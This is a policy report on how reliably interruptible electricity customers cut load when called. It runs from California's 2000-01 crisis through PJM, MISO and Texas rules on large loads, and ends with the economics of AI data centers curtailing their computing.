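PG&E's customers delivered 96 percent of the load reductions they owed and Edison's about 66 percent, though the two programs had similar discounts and penalties. The main difference was that PG&E had called on its customers in most years, while Edison had never called on its customers before 1998.

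That history probably shaped who joined. Economists call it adverse selection when a deal attracts the people who suit it least, because they know something about themselves that the other side doesn't. This happens in health insurance when sick people are the keenest to buy it, and with a discount for accepting rare interruptions when the keenest customers expect never to be interrupted or don't intend to cut their power use if they are.

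Suppose the discount is $100,000 per MW a year. A customer that never stops pays a penalty of $7,000 per MW for each hour of calls, so joining is profitable if it expects fewer than about 14 hours a year. Edison made no calls for most of the 1990s, so any customer could keep the whole discount, even a hospital that could not switch off. From 1992 to 2000, Edison's customers received $1.43 billion in discounts and incurred about $101 million in penalties, nearly all of them in 2000.

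San Diego's utility had 40 MW of interruptible customers who routinely cut their power use when asked. In 2000 a calculation error made its interruptible rate too generous, which may have drawn in another 34 MW. Most of those new customers failed to cut their use when the utility called.

An AI developer that makes a stop commitment in a quiet year, expecting the trigger never to be met, is in much the same position as Edison's customers in 1996.

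### Who switched off in 2000

The CPUC's staff asked Edison for each customer's record. The table gives some of the larger groups.

| Type of customer | Interruptible load (MW) | Share delivered, 2000 | Accounts offering over 99% of their load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly industry | 1,033 | 70% | 72% |
| Process industry | 130 | 91% | 75% |
| Other process industries | 112 | 93% | 90% |
| Hospitals | 88 | 40% | 76% |
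| Retail stores | 61 | 26% | 76% |
| Offices | 44 | 36% | 87% |

Across the program, 78 percent of accounts had offered more than 99 percent of their load, which earned the largest discount. The staff said that customers had "gamed" the rates by doing this. The table only partly supports the accusation, because the "other process" plants made this offer more often than hospitals or stores did, and they delivered 93 percent. Some factories can shut down completely, so a utility learns little from a promise to do so unless it also knows what kind of business the customer runs.

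Outright refusal was fairly rare. Just over 100 of the 1,484 accounts cut nothing when Edison called for cuts, and another 94 cut less than 10 percent. Many of the rest tried but fell short.

Edison's customers ran up $92.4 million in penalties in 2000. At $7,000 per MWh, that is equivalent to about 21 hours of calls, so a customer who ignored all of them would have owed roughly $145,000 per MW, more than the year's discount. The rate was about six times what PJM will charge for ordinary calls from 2028, yet a third of the load stayed on. A high penalty works best if customers think about it before they sign up, but by 2000 hospitals and shops were already in the program, and many had no safe way to switch off.

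Even PG&E's reliable customers would accept only so many calls. Its program let them leave each November, and in November 2000, after an average of 28.5 hours of calls that summer, customers with 124 MW left, about a fifth of the program. The research report *Direct participation of electrical loads in the California independent system operator markets* likewise found that frequent calls weakened customers' response and led many to leave the rate.

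### What the state did about the penalties

Most of Edison's customers could not leave that November because the CPUC had barred them from doing so in October, to protect the supply of interruptible load. In January 2001, PG&E called on its customers to cut their load as often as two or three times a day, for up to six hours each time, and used up the 100 hours of interruptions allowed for the year within four weeks. Edison made 11 or 12 of its 25 permitted calls.

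On January 26 the CPUC suspended the penalties and asked customers to keep cutting their power use voluntarily. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Campbell introduces relief bill for power users*, the chipmaker Conexant had incurred $5 million in penalties since October, and the city of Huntington Beach had incurred $1 million. A state legislator introduced a bill to make the relief permanent.

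*California within 300 Mw of outages; PUC seeks interruptible input* (Oil & Gas Journal) reported that, after the suspension, customers with hours left in Edison's program were not inclined to switch off, and quoted a comment that "we can only ask for volunteers." *California scrambles for interruptible load to avoid blackouts* (de Rouffignac, 2001) reported that the grid operator asked Edison for 1,100 MW of interruptible load on February 14, the thirtieth straight day of the state's highest alert.

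The staff advised against letting customers leave. Others had paid for these customers' discounts, and each megawatt-hour they failed to cut meant an hour without power for about 1,000 homes. In April the commissioners let them leave anyway, reasoning that nobody could have foreseen such a crisis and that grid operators would be better off knowing which customers would really stop using power. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because although customers had not expected such a crisis, Edison had stayed within the 25 calls a year that they had all accepted in writing.

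A departing customer could leave from its next bill, keep its discounts and pay the penalties it had incurred up to January 25. Or it could leave as of the previous November 1, repay the discounts it had received since then and owe no penalties for that period. The commissioners also restored penalties for future calls and limited calls to six hours a day, four days a week and 40 hours a month. They rejected a proposal to expel customers who failed to comply with three calls in a row, because a customer who wanted to leave could fail on purpose.

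The CPUC's *Memorandum Account Balances*, part of an April 2002 decision, lists the totals. Edison's customers incurred $199.8 million in penalties between October 1, 2000 and January 25, 2001. Edison waived $181.5 million of that, or 91 percent, for customers who left the program retroactively, and billed the remaining $18.3 million. PG&E's customers owed $7.0 million and San Diego's $1.6 million. The CPUC ordered the utilities to collect those sums, partly out of fairness to customers who had complied, but gave PG&E's customers a similar chance to give up their discounts instead of paying penalties.

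Letting customers repay their discounts instead of paying penalties saved the most money for those who had cut their load least. California Steel, an Edison customer with an average load of 38 MW, had promised to drop to 5 MW. It dropped to between 6.5 and 8.5 MW each time and incurred about $1.3 million in penalties, which it cleared by repaying $669,318 in discounts. A plant of the same size that had ignored every call would have incurred well over $10 million at the same rate, and could have cleared it by repaying the same $669,318. California Steel asked to repay only in proportion to its failures. The CPUC refused because the calculation would be too complicated for Edison, but let California Steel rejoin with a more realistic target.

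By the summer of 2001, customers with about 55 percent of Edison's interruptible load had left the program. California called on its remaining programs once that summer, on July 3, and got about 800 MW.

### August 2020 and September 2022

California next depended heavily on these customers in August 2020, when a heat wave led to rolling blackouts on two evenings. The internal market monitor at California ISO, the state's grid operator, reviewed the episode in *Demand response issues and performance* (2021). Its *Demand response issues and performance 2022* (2023) covers a hotter spell in September 2022, when there were no blackouts.

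| | August 2020 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility programs, mostly interruptible customers | 74% | 90% |
| Independent aggregators, on the worst days | about 45% | about 45% |

These figures are reported cuts as a share of what the operator scheduled. The companies do the calculations themselves, and surplus cuts at some sites make up for shortfalls at others.

Interruptible customers did much better in 2022 than Edison's had in 2000. On the high-demand days of 2022, the programs reserved for emergencies, mainly interruptible customers and farm pumps, delivered 89 percent. Many of the unsuitable customers had left long before, which may explain part of the improvement. Emergency calls also came on only three days in September 2022, whereas in early 2001 they went on for weeks. Even so, on September 6 the utility programs delivered about 850 MW between 6 and 7 p.m. but only 720 MW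 in the next hour, when the operator had asked for the same amount.

The independent aggregators had less visible ways of avoiding cuts. California charges sellers that fail to offer their capacity, but exempts any resource smaller than 1 MW. In August 2020, 49 percent of the aggregators' capacity was in resources below that size. The monitor recommended closing this loophole so that sellers could not escape the charge by splitting their customers into smaller groups, and by August 2022 the share was 16 percent. Sellers could also register a start-up time of several hours, which excused them from real-time calls unless the operator had scheduled them the day before. In August 2020, 71 percent of the aggregators' capacity was registered this way, up from 38 percent a year earlier. In the September 2022 heat wave, 87 percent of their evening offers were priced above $750 per MWh, and the operator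 scheduled fewer than half of the megawatts offered for the next day.

Some of these customers may need hours of notice or lose $750 by stopping. But the market rules also made it cheap not to cut. A seller that accepted a day-ahead schedule and then didn't cut paid for the missing energy at the five-minute price, which was usually lower than the day-ahead price. If it had sold a megawatt-hour at $1,000 and the five-minute price was $400, it would have kept $600 without reducing its use.

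### MISO's stricter credits

MISO has tried to deal with undelivered demand reductions by limiting how much a user can sell. Its rules use each resource's past performance to set its credit, the number of megawatts it may offer in the next capacity auction. In 2025 it proposed tougher rules for emergency resources, which make up nearly 95 percent of its demand-side capacity. FERC approved the rules, with Commissioner Judy Chang dissenting.

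One change affects customers who respond by running their own generators. MISO had not counted planned maintenance against a generator's credit. Ordinary power plants keep that exemption, but customers' emergency generators lose it. FERC's majority noted that these customers don't have to coordinate their maintenance with MISO, that MISO can't monitor their output in real time, and that they could register as ordinary market resources instead. Chang replied that the owners had offered to coordinate, with the same 120 days' notice that power plants give, and that one could excuse any unfair rule by pointing to the option of registering differently. The argument for accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because a generator under maintenance can't help in an emergency whether it belongs to a customer or a power plant.

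Chang's objection to a second change is stronger. A resource now has to be available for every hour of an event, or MISO treats it as absent for the whole event. Suppose a 100 MW resource faces four 15-hour events in a season and misses one hour of one event. MISO would cap its credit at 75 MW, even though it was available for 59 of 60 hours. With only one event in the season, the same missed hour could reduce the credit to zero. The rule also weakens the incentive for partial cuts, since a factory that can stay off for 14 of the 15 hours earns no more credit for that event than one that never stops.

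MISO will also judge emergency resources on one year of data, instead of the three or more years they could previously submit. It wanted a strong incentive without letting one bad season count for too long. Its market monitor thought both periods would give similar incentives, but the shorter one would make credits vary more from year to year. The users that respond fastest will need meters that record every five minutes, although many household meters record only every 15 minutes.

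### Better delivery or a smaller pool

Strict rules can shrink a program without reducing how much load it cuts. If every customer behind Edison's 636 MW shortfall had left in 2000, the program would have been a third smaller on paper but would have cut just as much load, and operators would have planned better with the smaller number.

In California, all programs together delivered 800 MW in July 2001, well below the 1,213 MW that Edison's customers alone had averaged the year before, so some of the load that left had been delivering. Widespread conservation that summer also left less to cut. The staff had warned that good customers would leave too, because they could join a newer program with better terms. By the end of 2001 the state had about 1,420 MW signed up, down from 2,290 MW in January and short of the 2,500 MW goal. In 2022 the large utilities' emergency programs totaled roughly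 950 MW. They performed far better than Edison's program had, but they gave the grid fewer megawatts.

PJM's experience was milder. For the year starting in June 2020, it required users to be available all year instead of mainly in summer. Some analysts had predicted that participation would fall by half or more, according to Guidehouse Insights' *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction Shows Drop in Demand Response, but Not Catastrophic* (2017). The drop was smaller, with offers of about 9,850 MW according to Utility Dive. The auction price in most of the region also fell for that year, from $100 to $76.53 per MW per day, so the stricter rules were not the only reason to leave. But sellers still offered only 8,020 MW for the year starting in June 2026, when the price was more than four times as high.

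In MISO's 2026/27 auction, demand-side resources won more than 13,000 MW of commitments, of which customers' generators supplied more than 4,000 MW. The loss of the maintenance exemption therefore affects at most about a third of the committed capacity, while the every-hour rule applies to nearly all of it.

Frequent calls may drive away more users than strict rules do. PG&E's penalties in November 2000 were the same as they had been for years, but a fifth of the load left after one busy summer. This lends some support to the warning, reported by Advanced Energy United, that repeated calls could push existing users out of PJM's programs. Most of the California customers who spoke to the CPUC had said they did not want to be part of the state's everyday power supply. The commissioners therefore invited proposals, in the *Interruptible Programs* part of the April 2002 decision, for two kinds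 of payment, one for customers who would stop in a rare emergency and another for those the state could call on every year.

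## Who controls the switch

In 2000, interruptible customers in California could keep using power when called on to cut it, because their own staff controlled the equipment. Edison could charge a hospital for ignoring a call, but the hospital did its own switching. In other arrangements, someone other than the customer makes the decision or controls the switch.

| Arrangement | Who decides when the grid is short | Who or what cuts the load | Example |
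|---|---|---|---|
| Public appeal | Each customer | The customer | California's text message, September 2022 |
| Paid request | The customer, who may owe a penalty | The customer | PJM's calls in 2025 and 2026 |
| Equipment the utility operates | The utility | The utility, by remote signal | Thermostats in Colorado, August 2022 |
| Frequency relay | Nobody | A relay at the customer's site | Reserves in Texas |
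| Legal power to disconnect | The grid operator | The utility | Load shedding in Texas, February 2021 |

Results improve roughly from the top of the table to the bottom, though they come from different grids and different days. The risk of cutting the wrong load also increases down the table, because the user has less chance to object.

### Asking, and asking for money

A public appeal to use less electricity is easy to issue, but nobody has to comply. The federal reliability standard quoted in the Department of Energy's July 2026 order lets operators include public appeals in their emergency plans, alongside forced load shedding.

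Public appeals to use less power sometimes work. On September 6, 2022, with California close to rolling blackouts, the state sent an emergency text message to millions of phones just before 6 p.m., and demand fell by more than 1,000 MW within minutes. The state's grid operator, California ISO, ordered no rolling blackouts that evening, though several municipal utilities in Northern California cut off some customers because of a miscommunication. But that message was rare and the danger was obvious. *The perverse impact of calling for energy conservation* (Holladay, Price and Wanamaker, 2015) examines more routine appeals by utilities and finds no significant relief in the most strained hours. Instead, generation rose in the off-peak hours, probably because people overcompensated when they moved their laundry and cooling to other times of day.

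Large power users have less reason than households to respond to an appeal, because each can see what stopping will cost. When ERCOT asked all of Texas to use less power in January 2024, the operators of some large flexible loads ignored the request.

Paying large electricity users to reduce demand helps, but their staff still decide whether to cut. In the summer of 2025, when ignoring a call to do so carried no penalty, users on the PJM grid delivered 67 percent of the reductions they had promised.

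### Switches that the utility operates

On August 30, 2022, about 22,000 households in Colorado could not turn up their air conditioning. They had joined a program that gave them a bill credit for letting their utility, Xcel Energy, adjust their thermostats on hot days. Customers could normally override the utility's setting, but Xcel's terms allowed it to lock the thermostats in an emergency, and that day it did so for the first time in years.

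Xcel had the same equipment in the same homes on ordinary days and on August 30, but on August 30 customers could not override it. To judge a contract that promises remote control, one therefore needs to know whether the customer can cancel the signal.

Remote control may also explain why the utility-run programs in PJM delivered 112 percent in the summer of 2025, though PJM doesn't publish how many of them use it. Remote control suits air conditioners and water heaters, which can stop for an hour without harm. Stopping a steel furnace remotely could ruin it, so industrial contracts usually provide for notice and leave the shutdown to the plant's crew.

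### Relays, and the night of February 15, 2021

A frequency relay, like those used for Responsive Reserve Service in Texas, switches off the load without anyone sending a signal. The manager's only decision comes earlier, when the company sells the reserve and arms the relay. After that, the value of running doesn't affect whether the load switches off.

During Winter Storm Uri, ERCOT declared EEA 2, the level at which it instructs these users to stop, just after 1 a.m. on February 15. Shortly before 2 a.m. the frequency fell to 59.302 cycles per second, according to ERCOT's review of the storm, far below the 59.7 at which the relays act. Any seller still running with an armed relay should have dropped off by then. It is hard to say how many megawatts the relays themselves removed, since many plants had already stopped because of ERCOT's instruction, the cold or a lack of gas. Relays cannot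 reduce demand at plants that are already idle, just as PJM's calls brought little reduction from idle factories at Christmas 2022.

The utilities have relays of their own, which black out whole neighborhoods in stages. The first stage is set at 59.3 cycles per second, and the grid came within 0.002 of setting it off. The frequency stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. After nine minutes, power plants could have begun disconnecting to protect their equipment, and the Texas grid might have collapsed. Operators stopped the fall by ordering more and more load shedding.

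Forced disconnection worked as intended, and no customer could refuse it, but it also cut power to some of the gas wells and compressors that supplied the power plants. The paid programs had a similar problem. *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King et al., 2021) reports that dozens of electricity meters in the power plants' fuel supply chain were enrolled in the Emergency Response Service. When ERCOT called on that program, customers at those sites who complied reduced the fuel supply to generators, so full compliance there would have made the shortage worse.

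### Senate Bill 6 in Texas

Load shedding in Texas has mostly meant opening the local circuits that serve homes and shops. Very large customers connect directly to transmission lines and were usually left out of rotating outages. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, was partly an attempt to make it possible to cut power to new ones in an emergency. It covers customers that ask for 75 MW or more at one site, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas may lower that threshold. The law adds three kinds of control.

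| Power | Which users | When ERCOT may use it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid demand reduction | Large loads that offer it in a competition | When it expects an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | The user cuts its load until ERCOT releases it |
| Run backup or cut | Large loads whose own generators can carry at least half their demand | After it has used its other market reserves, except those that respond to frequency | The user starts its generators or reduces |
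| Remote disconnection | Large loads connected after December 31, 2025 | During load shedding | The utility cuts the load off through equipment installed before the site connects |

The paid service excludes any load that already cuts its use when power is expensive, and any that sells ERCOT a different reserve. These rules should keep out most bitcoin mines and prevent payments for cuts that would have happened anyway.

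The other two powers can be used without the user's consent. Texans nicknamed the law the "kill switch" bill because of its remote disconnection rule, but the name overstates what the law does. New large loads can be disconnected once load shedding has begun, but the law doesn't require all of them to be disconnected before any homes are. It asks the utility and the customer to coordinate the shutdown where they can. It also exempts critical gas facilities and critical industrial customers, which reflects what went wrong in 2021.

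The law also doesn't require a remote switch at most of the mines that cut 4,100 MW during Winter Storm Fern, because they connected long before 2026. The storm was the hardest winter test since the law passed, but ERCOT got through it without an emergency alert. It shed no load, so it had no chance to try the new equipment, which few sites would have had installed by then. The law left much of the detail to the commission and ERCOT, and the first real use will probably show whether a 500 MW site can disconnect in an orderly way.

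### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

PJM has spent more than a year trying to get a stronger arrangement than Texas has, under which new data centers would always be cut off first in a grid emergency.

Its first version, in August 2025, was called "non-capacity-backed load." A new customer of 50 MW or more could connect without anyone buying capacity for it, but in a shortage PJM would cut its power before that of other large customers. Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned, PJM Revises Sept. 15* (2025) collected the reactions, almost all of them hostile. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, said that the plan exceeded PJM's jurisdiction and undermined its market. Exelon, which owns utilities in Chicago, Philadelphia and Baltimore, argued that reliability rules don't allow a grid operator to plan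 routine load shedding for one class of customer instead of having enough power.

The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, doubted that data centers wanting 99.999 percent uptime, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year, would accept the cuts. PJM's six calls in the summer of 2025 all covered Baltimore and lasted about 39 hours in total. A new data center there, if it was first to be cut each time, could have been without grid power for all 39 hours. Backup generators can cover such a gap, which weakens the objection, but only if they start and their permits let them run that long.

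In September 2025 PJM changed who would choose the customers. PJM would calculate how much load had to be interruptible and divide the total among utilities and electricity suppliers, who would assign it to individual sites. A data center that brought its own generation or joined a demand response program would get credit for it. *PJM's Big Experiment is About to Begin*, a commentary on a later version by the consultancy Ascend Analytics, explains that PJM handed over the job because it has no authority to force a customer to reduce its use and can only tell a utility to do so.

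The market monitor preferred refusing to connect data centers over planning to cut their power. In November 2025 it asked FERC to confirm that PJM may add large data centers only if it can serve them reliably, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grid Watchdog Wants PJM to Have Authority to Reject Data Centers* (2025). Power plant owners and utilities protested that the monitor had not shown PJM to be breaking any reliability standard, and the Data Center Coalition asked FERC to dismiss the complaint. RTO Insider reported that FERC denied it. By then the data center industry had opposed both the plan to connect its sites but cut them first in a shortage, and the proposal to delay connecting them until there was enough power. That seems to have left PJM no option in a shortage except to spread the cuts over everyone.

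#### The August 2026 version

PJM's members endorsed a milder idea, a voluntary registry to match large loads with new power plants. The board rejected it because it "would not provide sufficient assurance" of covering the shortfall, according to E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. On August 13, 2026, PJM filed its own plan, Interim Resource Adequacy Service, with FERC. PJM said in the filing that data centers account for 30 of the 32 GW of demand growth it forecast between 2024 and 2030, according to the American Public Power Association.

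The plan worked in steps:

1. Every new customer with a peak of 50 MW or more would go on a registry that recorded its location, its utility and whether it had its own supply.
2. A customer with too little new capacity would be exposed only for the difference. A 300 MW data center that brought 200 MW of new generation would have 100 MW subject to cuts. POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* describes this as the "uncovered portion" of the load.
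3. From June 2027, when supplies ran short, PJM would tell each zone of its territory how much to cut, in proportion to the zone's share of uncovered new load.
4. The zone's utilities, working with the state, would cut the individual customers.

Under the earlier "connect and manage" outline, PJM would have cut power to these users just before using emergency demand response, without paying them. Under the filed plan, which PJM (2026) summarized in July, the cuts would come before even the pre-emergency programs, and local utilities would credit the users they cut, under arrangements with state regulators.

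PJM's *A Reliability Framework for Rapid Large Load Growth* shows where the new step would sit among the ones it already has.

| Alert level | Steps available to PJM |
|---|---|
| EEA 1 | Cut uncovered new large loads (proposed); call pre-emergency demand response |
| EEA 2 | Call emergency demand response; run power plants at emergency output; ask for voluntary cuts |
| EEA 3 | Order backup generators to run; lower the voltage; shed load |

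New data centers would therefore lose grid power well before anyone asked the Ohio plant to turn down its furnaces, even though the plant's owner is paid millions of dollars a year to be ready to do so. PJM defended this order by saying that the paid users had sold a service, while the data centers had avoided paying for one.

#### FERC says no

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan, mainly on jurisdictional grounds. A data center that buys electricity from its local utility is a retail customer, and the states, not FERC, regulate retail service. FERC found that PJM's provisions appeared to put obligations directly on such customers and would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed." Gayed (2026) quotes the order at some length for investors in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*.

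PJM had tried to avoid this by leaving the power cuts to the utilities, but that wasn't enough because the utilities would have been following a list of eligible customers set by PJM's rules.

FERC also said that the plan might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM had argued the opposite in a section of its filing. If two identical data centers stood on the same road, one connected in 2025 and the other in 2027, they would strain the grid equally on a hot evening, but only the newer one would lose power. PJM could answer that the older one connected when the region still had enough capacity, but that doesn't change the strain it puts on the grid now, so PJM would need another argument to persuade FERC.

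Two parts of PJM's plan survived, the 50 MW definition of a large load and the registry. PJM can list the new data centers, but it has no approved way to cut their power first. *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), from the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest, says the decision leaves the matter largely to the states. PJM covers 13 states and the District of Columbia, and each could adopt different rules. Texas could write one law because ERCOT's grid lies inside the state and the same legislature oversees the utilities, the grid operator and the retail market.

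In November PJM returned to FERC with a different proposal, a single one-year study of requests to connect large loads and power plants. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that other grid operators' filings dealt with flexible loads and with rules for customers that bring their own capacity. Until a state acts, a PJM shortage still ends with PJM telling a utility how many megawatts to shed and the utility choosing which circuits to cut.

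### Federal orders to run backup generators

While PJM and FERC argued about disconnecting data centers, the Department of Energy found a way to take them off the grid without shutting them down. Most large data centers own enough diesel or gas generators to run through a blackout. If a site switches to its generators, the grid operator gets the same relief as from a disconnection, and the computers keep working.

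The legal basis is section 202(c) of the 1935 Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order almost any temporary change in how the power system runs during an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events since 2000 in which the Energy Department used this power. Between 2000 and 2024, the department ordered power plants to run or connected the Texas grid to its neighbors. Ordering customers to run their own backup equipment seems to be new.

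On January 22, 2026, with Winter Storm Fern approaching, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would issue backup generation orders on two conditions. The operators had to have run out of ordinary power plants, and the generators could not belong to critical sites such as hospitals. The department estimated that 35 GW of backup generation was unused across the country. Two days later, ERCOT received an order covering data centers and other major facilities until January 27. According to the Congressional Research Service, seven grid operators requested and received backup orders for Fern and the cold weeks after it.

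#### How an order works

The July order for PJM has the clearest chain of command. The secretary declares an emergency and authorizes PJM to direct the generators to run, as a last resort before EEA 3 or during it. PJM passes the direction to transmission owners and local utilities, who pass it to the sites. The sites must then run their generators. They can seek to recover their costs, but they earn no availability payment because the generators don't count as capacity. PJM has one day to send the department a list of every generator it directed to run.

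That is a legal duty, but the customer still controls the switch. Staff at the data center start the engines, and the utility sees only whether the site's power draw falls. The main difference from PJM's demand response is that the customer never agreed to the duty and can't withdraw from it.

PJM asked for these orders repeatedly in 2026. For May 18, it projected less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the peak. It asked again on June 27, forecasting about 162,860 MW of demand on July 2, and the forecast was almost exactly right. On the evening of July 2, PJM came closest to using its authority under the orders to direct backup generators. It had told flexible loads around Baltimore and Washington to cut demand immediately, and directing the generators was among the few steps left before load shedding. PJM got through the peak without doing so and asked for an extension of the order the next day.

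#### How much has run

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026) calls the winter orders "the largest demand response program in American history." That is true only of the capacity the orders could have reached. The only figure the fact sheet gives for capacity used is about 300 MW in Florida on February 2, when more than 100 local entities ran their generators. That is under 3 MW per entity, and less than 1 percent of the 35 GW the department says exists. The only users the fact sheet names are Publix grocery stores, and a Florida utility said hundreds of them had switched to backup power. The fact sheet doesn't mention any data center that switched.

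The fact sheet lists five requests and five orders, while the Congressional Research Service counts seven operators, possibly because the fact sheet came out on February 6, before the cold ended. Seven more orders followed in the summer. In October the Congressional Research Service still described the extent of actual use as "unclear." If PJM had directed any generators to run, the department would have received a list of them within a day, so it should know what happened in that region. Public evidence shows that the orders exist, that grid operators want them, and that a few hundred megawatts of generation ran in one state on one day. It doesn't show what share of data centers would obey promptly, or how many of the generators would start and keep running for eight hours in the heat.

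The courts have begun to limit the department's emergency power. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open, ruling that the law covers risks that call for an immediate response from the department. The backup orders are easier to defend legally because grid operators asked for them and they lasted days, but a standing order for every summer might not be.

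Cutting a data center's grid supply doesn't stop the work inside if backup generators take over, so a government that wanted to halt an AI training run would need to control something other than its grid connection.

### Data centers that leave without being asked

Data centers can leave the grid very fast. They do it to protect themselves, with nobody at the grid operator involved.

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia made the voltage dip. Protective equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, reviewed the event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). About 1,500 MW of load, nearly all of it data centers, dropped off the grid simultaneously, although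 none of the grid's own equipment had disconnected it.

The cause was a sensible rule in each data center's backup power system. The system covers short voltage dips with batteries, but a common setting treats three dips within a minute as a sign that the grid is unreliable. The site then moves to its generators and stays on them until somebody switches it back by hand. Dozens of data centers had similar settings and experienced the same dips, so they all disconnected together.

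A sudden loss of demand is also dangerous, because it leaves the grid with too much power. When the 1,500 MW disconnected, the frequency rose, the local voltage climbed to about 7 percent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was holding the voltage up. If voltage goes high enough, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, and the surplus can turn into a shortage within seconds. Reconnecting the sites also takes care, because 1,500 MW returning at once is like a large city switching on.

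In the summer of 2026, more than 3,000 MW of data center demand in Virginia dropped off the grid within seconds, twice as much as in the earlier incident. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, argues that NERC's 2024 investigation had already explained the problem and that mandatory "ride-through" rules, which would make data centers stay connected through brief dips, are coming soon. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, complains that policy has focused on who pays for data centers and neglected how they behave.

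On June 24, 2025, PJM called on the customers it pays to cut demand across 13 states, gave them up to two hours' notice and got 2,936 MW. The Virginia data centers cut slightly more in seconds, without payment. These sites clearly have the equipment for a fast, deep cut, but their owners control it. They set it to respond to a dip in voltage, and it is as likely to switch load off on a mild night with power to spare as during an emergency.

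The Virginia grid is part of a network covering most of eastern North America, which helped it withstand the sudden loss of load. Texas has a much smaller network to draw on. ERCOT has estimated that its grid can safely lose about 2,600 MW of load at once, so a repeat of the Virginia event in Texas would exceed that limit.

FERC set deadlines for data center reliability standards at its July 2026 meeting, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM capacity auction results compound 'alarm bells'*. Other measures in this field are meant to get loads to switch off, but under a ride-through rule the operator wants the load to stay on when its owner would rather disconnect. A data center that stays connected through a severe voltage dip risks damage to its machines for the benefit of its neighbors on the grid.

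The remote switches in Senate Bill 6 will need the same care. An operator who disconnected six 500 MW sites at once during a shortage would remove 3,000 MW of load and push the Texas frequency above its limit. An intruder who got into the control system could do the same deliberately on any day.

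## AI data centers as interruptible loads

Some AI developers now promise utilities that their data centers will draw less power when the grid runs short. Google has signed contracts covering 1,000 MW, and OpenAI has promised cuts of up to 1,000 MW at one campus in Georgia. These promises are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether AI developers will give up computing when someone outside the company calls for it. There is good evidence that developers are able to cut back, but very little so far on whether they do so when called on.

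### What an hour of computing is worth

AI data centers do most of their work on accelerators, which are chips built for the huge volumes of arithmetic that AI models need. Companies rent these chips to each other by the hour, so the rent is a rough market price for what a data center loses when it switches one off. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, describe a 130 kW cluster of 96 recent NVIDIA chips, or about 1.35 kW per chip. Allowing a little more for cooling, a chip that draws 1.4 kW and rents for $2 an hour gives:

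value of running = $2 ÷ 1.4 kW × 1,000 = $1,429 per MWh

That is about 20 times the $69 per MWh that a bitcoin miner with 30-joule machines earns at a hashprice of $50 and, by coincidence, almost exactly what PJM pays for each MWh cut during a call. The table shows whether a data center that saves $80 per MWh on power should stop or carry on during a PJM call at different rents, if only money matters and it has no other options.

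| Rent per chip-hour | Value of running per MWh | Ordinary call, until May 2028 | Ordinary call, from June 2028 | Performance assessment interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $714 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| $2 | $1,429 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| $3 | $2,143 | Keep running | Stop | Stop |
| $4 | $2,857 | Keep running | Keep running | Stop |
| $6 | $4,286 | Keep running | Keep running | Keep running |

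Rent can be a poor guide to what a particular developer loses. A company that is short of chips and racing to finish a model may value an hour of computing far above the market price, while one that will have spare chips next week can postpone a job and lose almost nothing.

Data centers can also run their chips at reduced power, which is cheaper than stopping because the chips often lose less speed than power. Suppose a limit on the chips cuts power by 25 percent and output by 10 percent. Each megawatt-hour saved then costs 10/25 as much as it would if the chips stopped, or $571 at a rent of $2. Even at a rent of $4, it would cost $1,143, which is less than PJM's payment.

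### Ways to draw less from the grid

In September 2026 Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI, a startup that sells software for managing data centers' power use, founded an alliance to promote flexible data centers. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) lists several ways a site can draw less power, including shifting its computing work, discharging batteries and using its own generation. These methods differ in cost and in whether any computing stops.

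| Method | Main cost | How long it can last | Does the company compute less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the power each chip may use | Slower jobs | Hours or longer | Yes, somewhat |
| Pause training or delay batch work | All the output of the paused jobs until they resume | Hours; longer delays cost more | Yes, until the jobs catch up |
| Send users' requests to another site | Slightly slower answers, and spare chips elsewhere | As long as the other site has room | No |
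| Run on batteries | Buying the batteries | Usually two to four hours for a large grid battery | No |
| Run on backup generators | Fuel, and pollution for the neighbors | Until the fuel or the permitted hours run out | No |

Pausing a training run is fairly easy because the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, and the run can restart from the last one. Batch work, such as processing a large archive of documents overnight, can also be delayed because no user is waiting for the results. Chatbot users need answers right away, so an operator has to send their requests elsewhere or keep serving them.

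Diesel is cheap compared with lost computing. A large generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so at $4 a gallon the fuel costs $280, about a fifth of the value of running at a $2 rent. Batteries cost more if a site uses them only in emergencies. At an assumed price of $250,000 per megawatt-hour of storage, a battery that discharges fully ten times a year for 15 years costs about $1,670 per megawatt-hour delivered. Its owner can lower that cost by charging it at night and discharging it every evening.

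When a data center with working generators and a permit to run them is called on to cut its grid demand, it has a strong reason to start the generators and almost no reason to slow its chips. A score of 100 percent achieved by running on diesel would therefore not show whether the owner was willing to give up computing.

### Trials in Phoenix, London and Virginia

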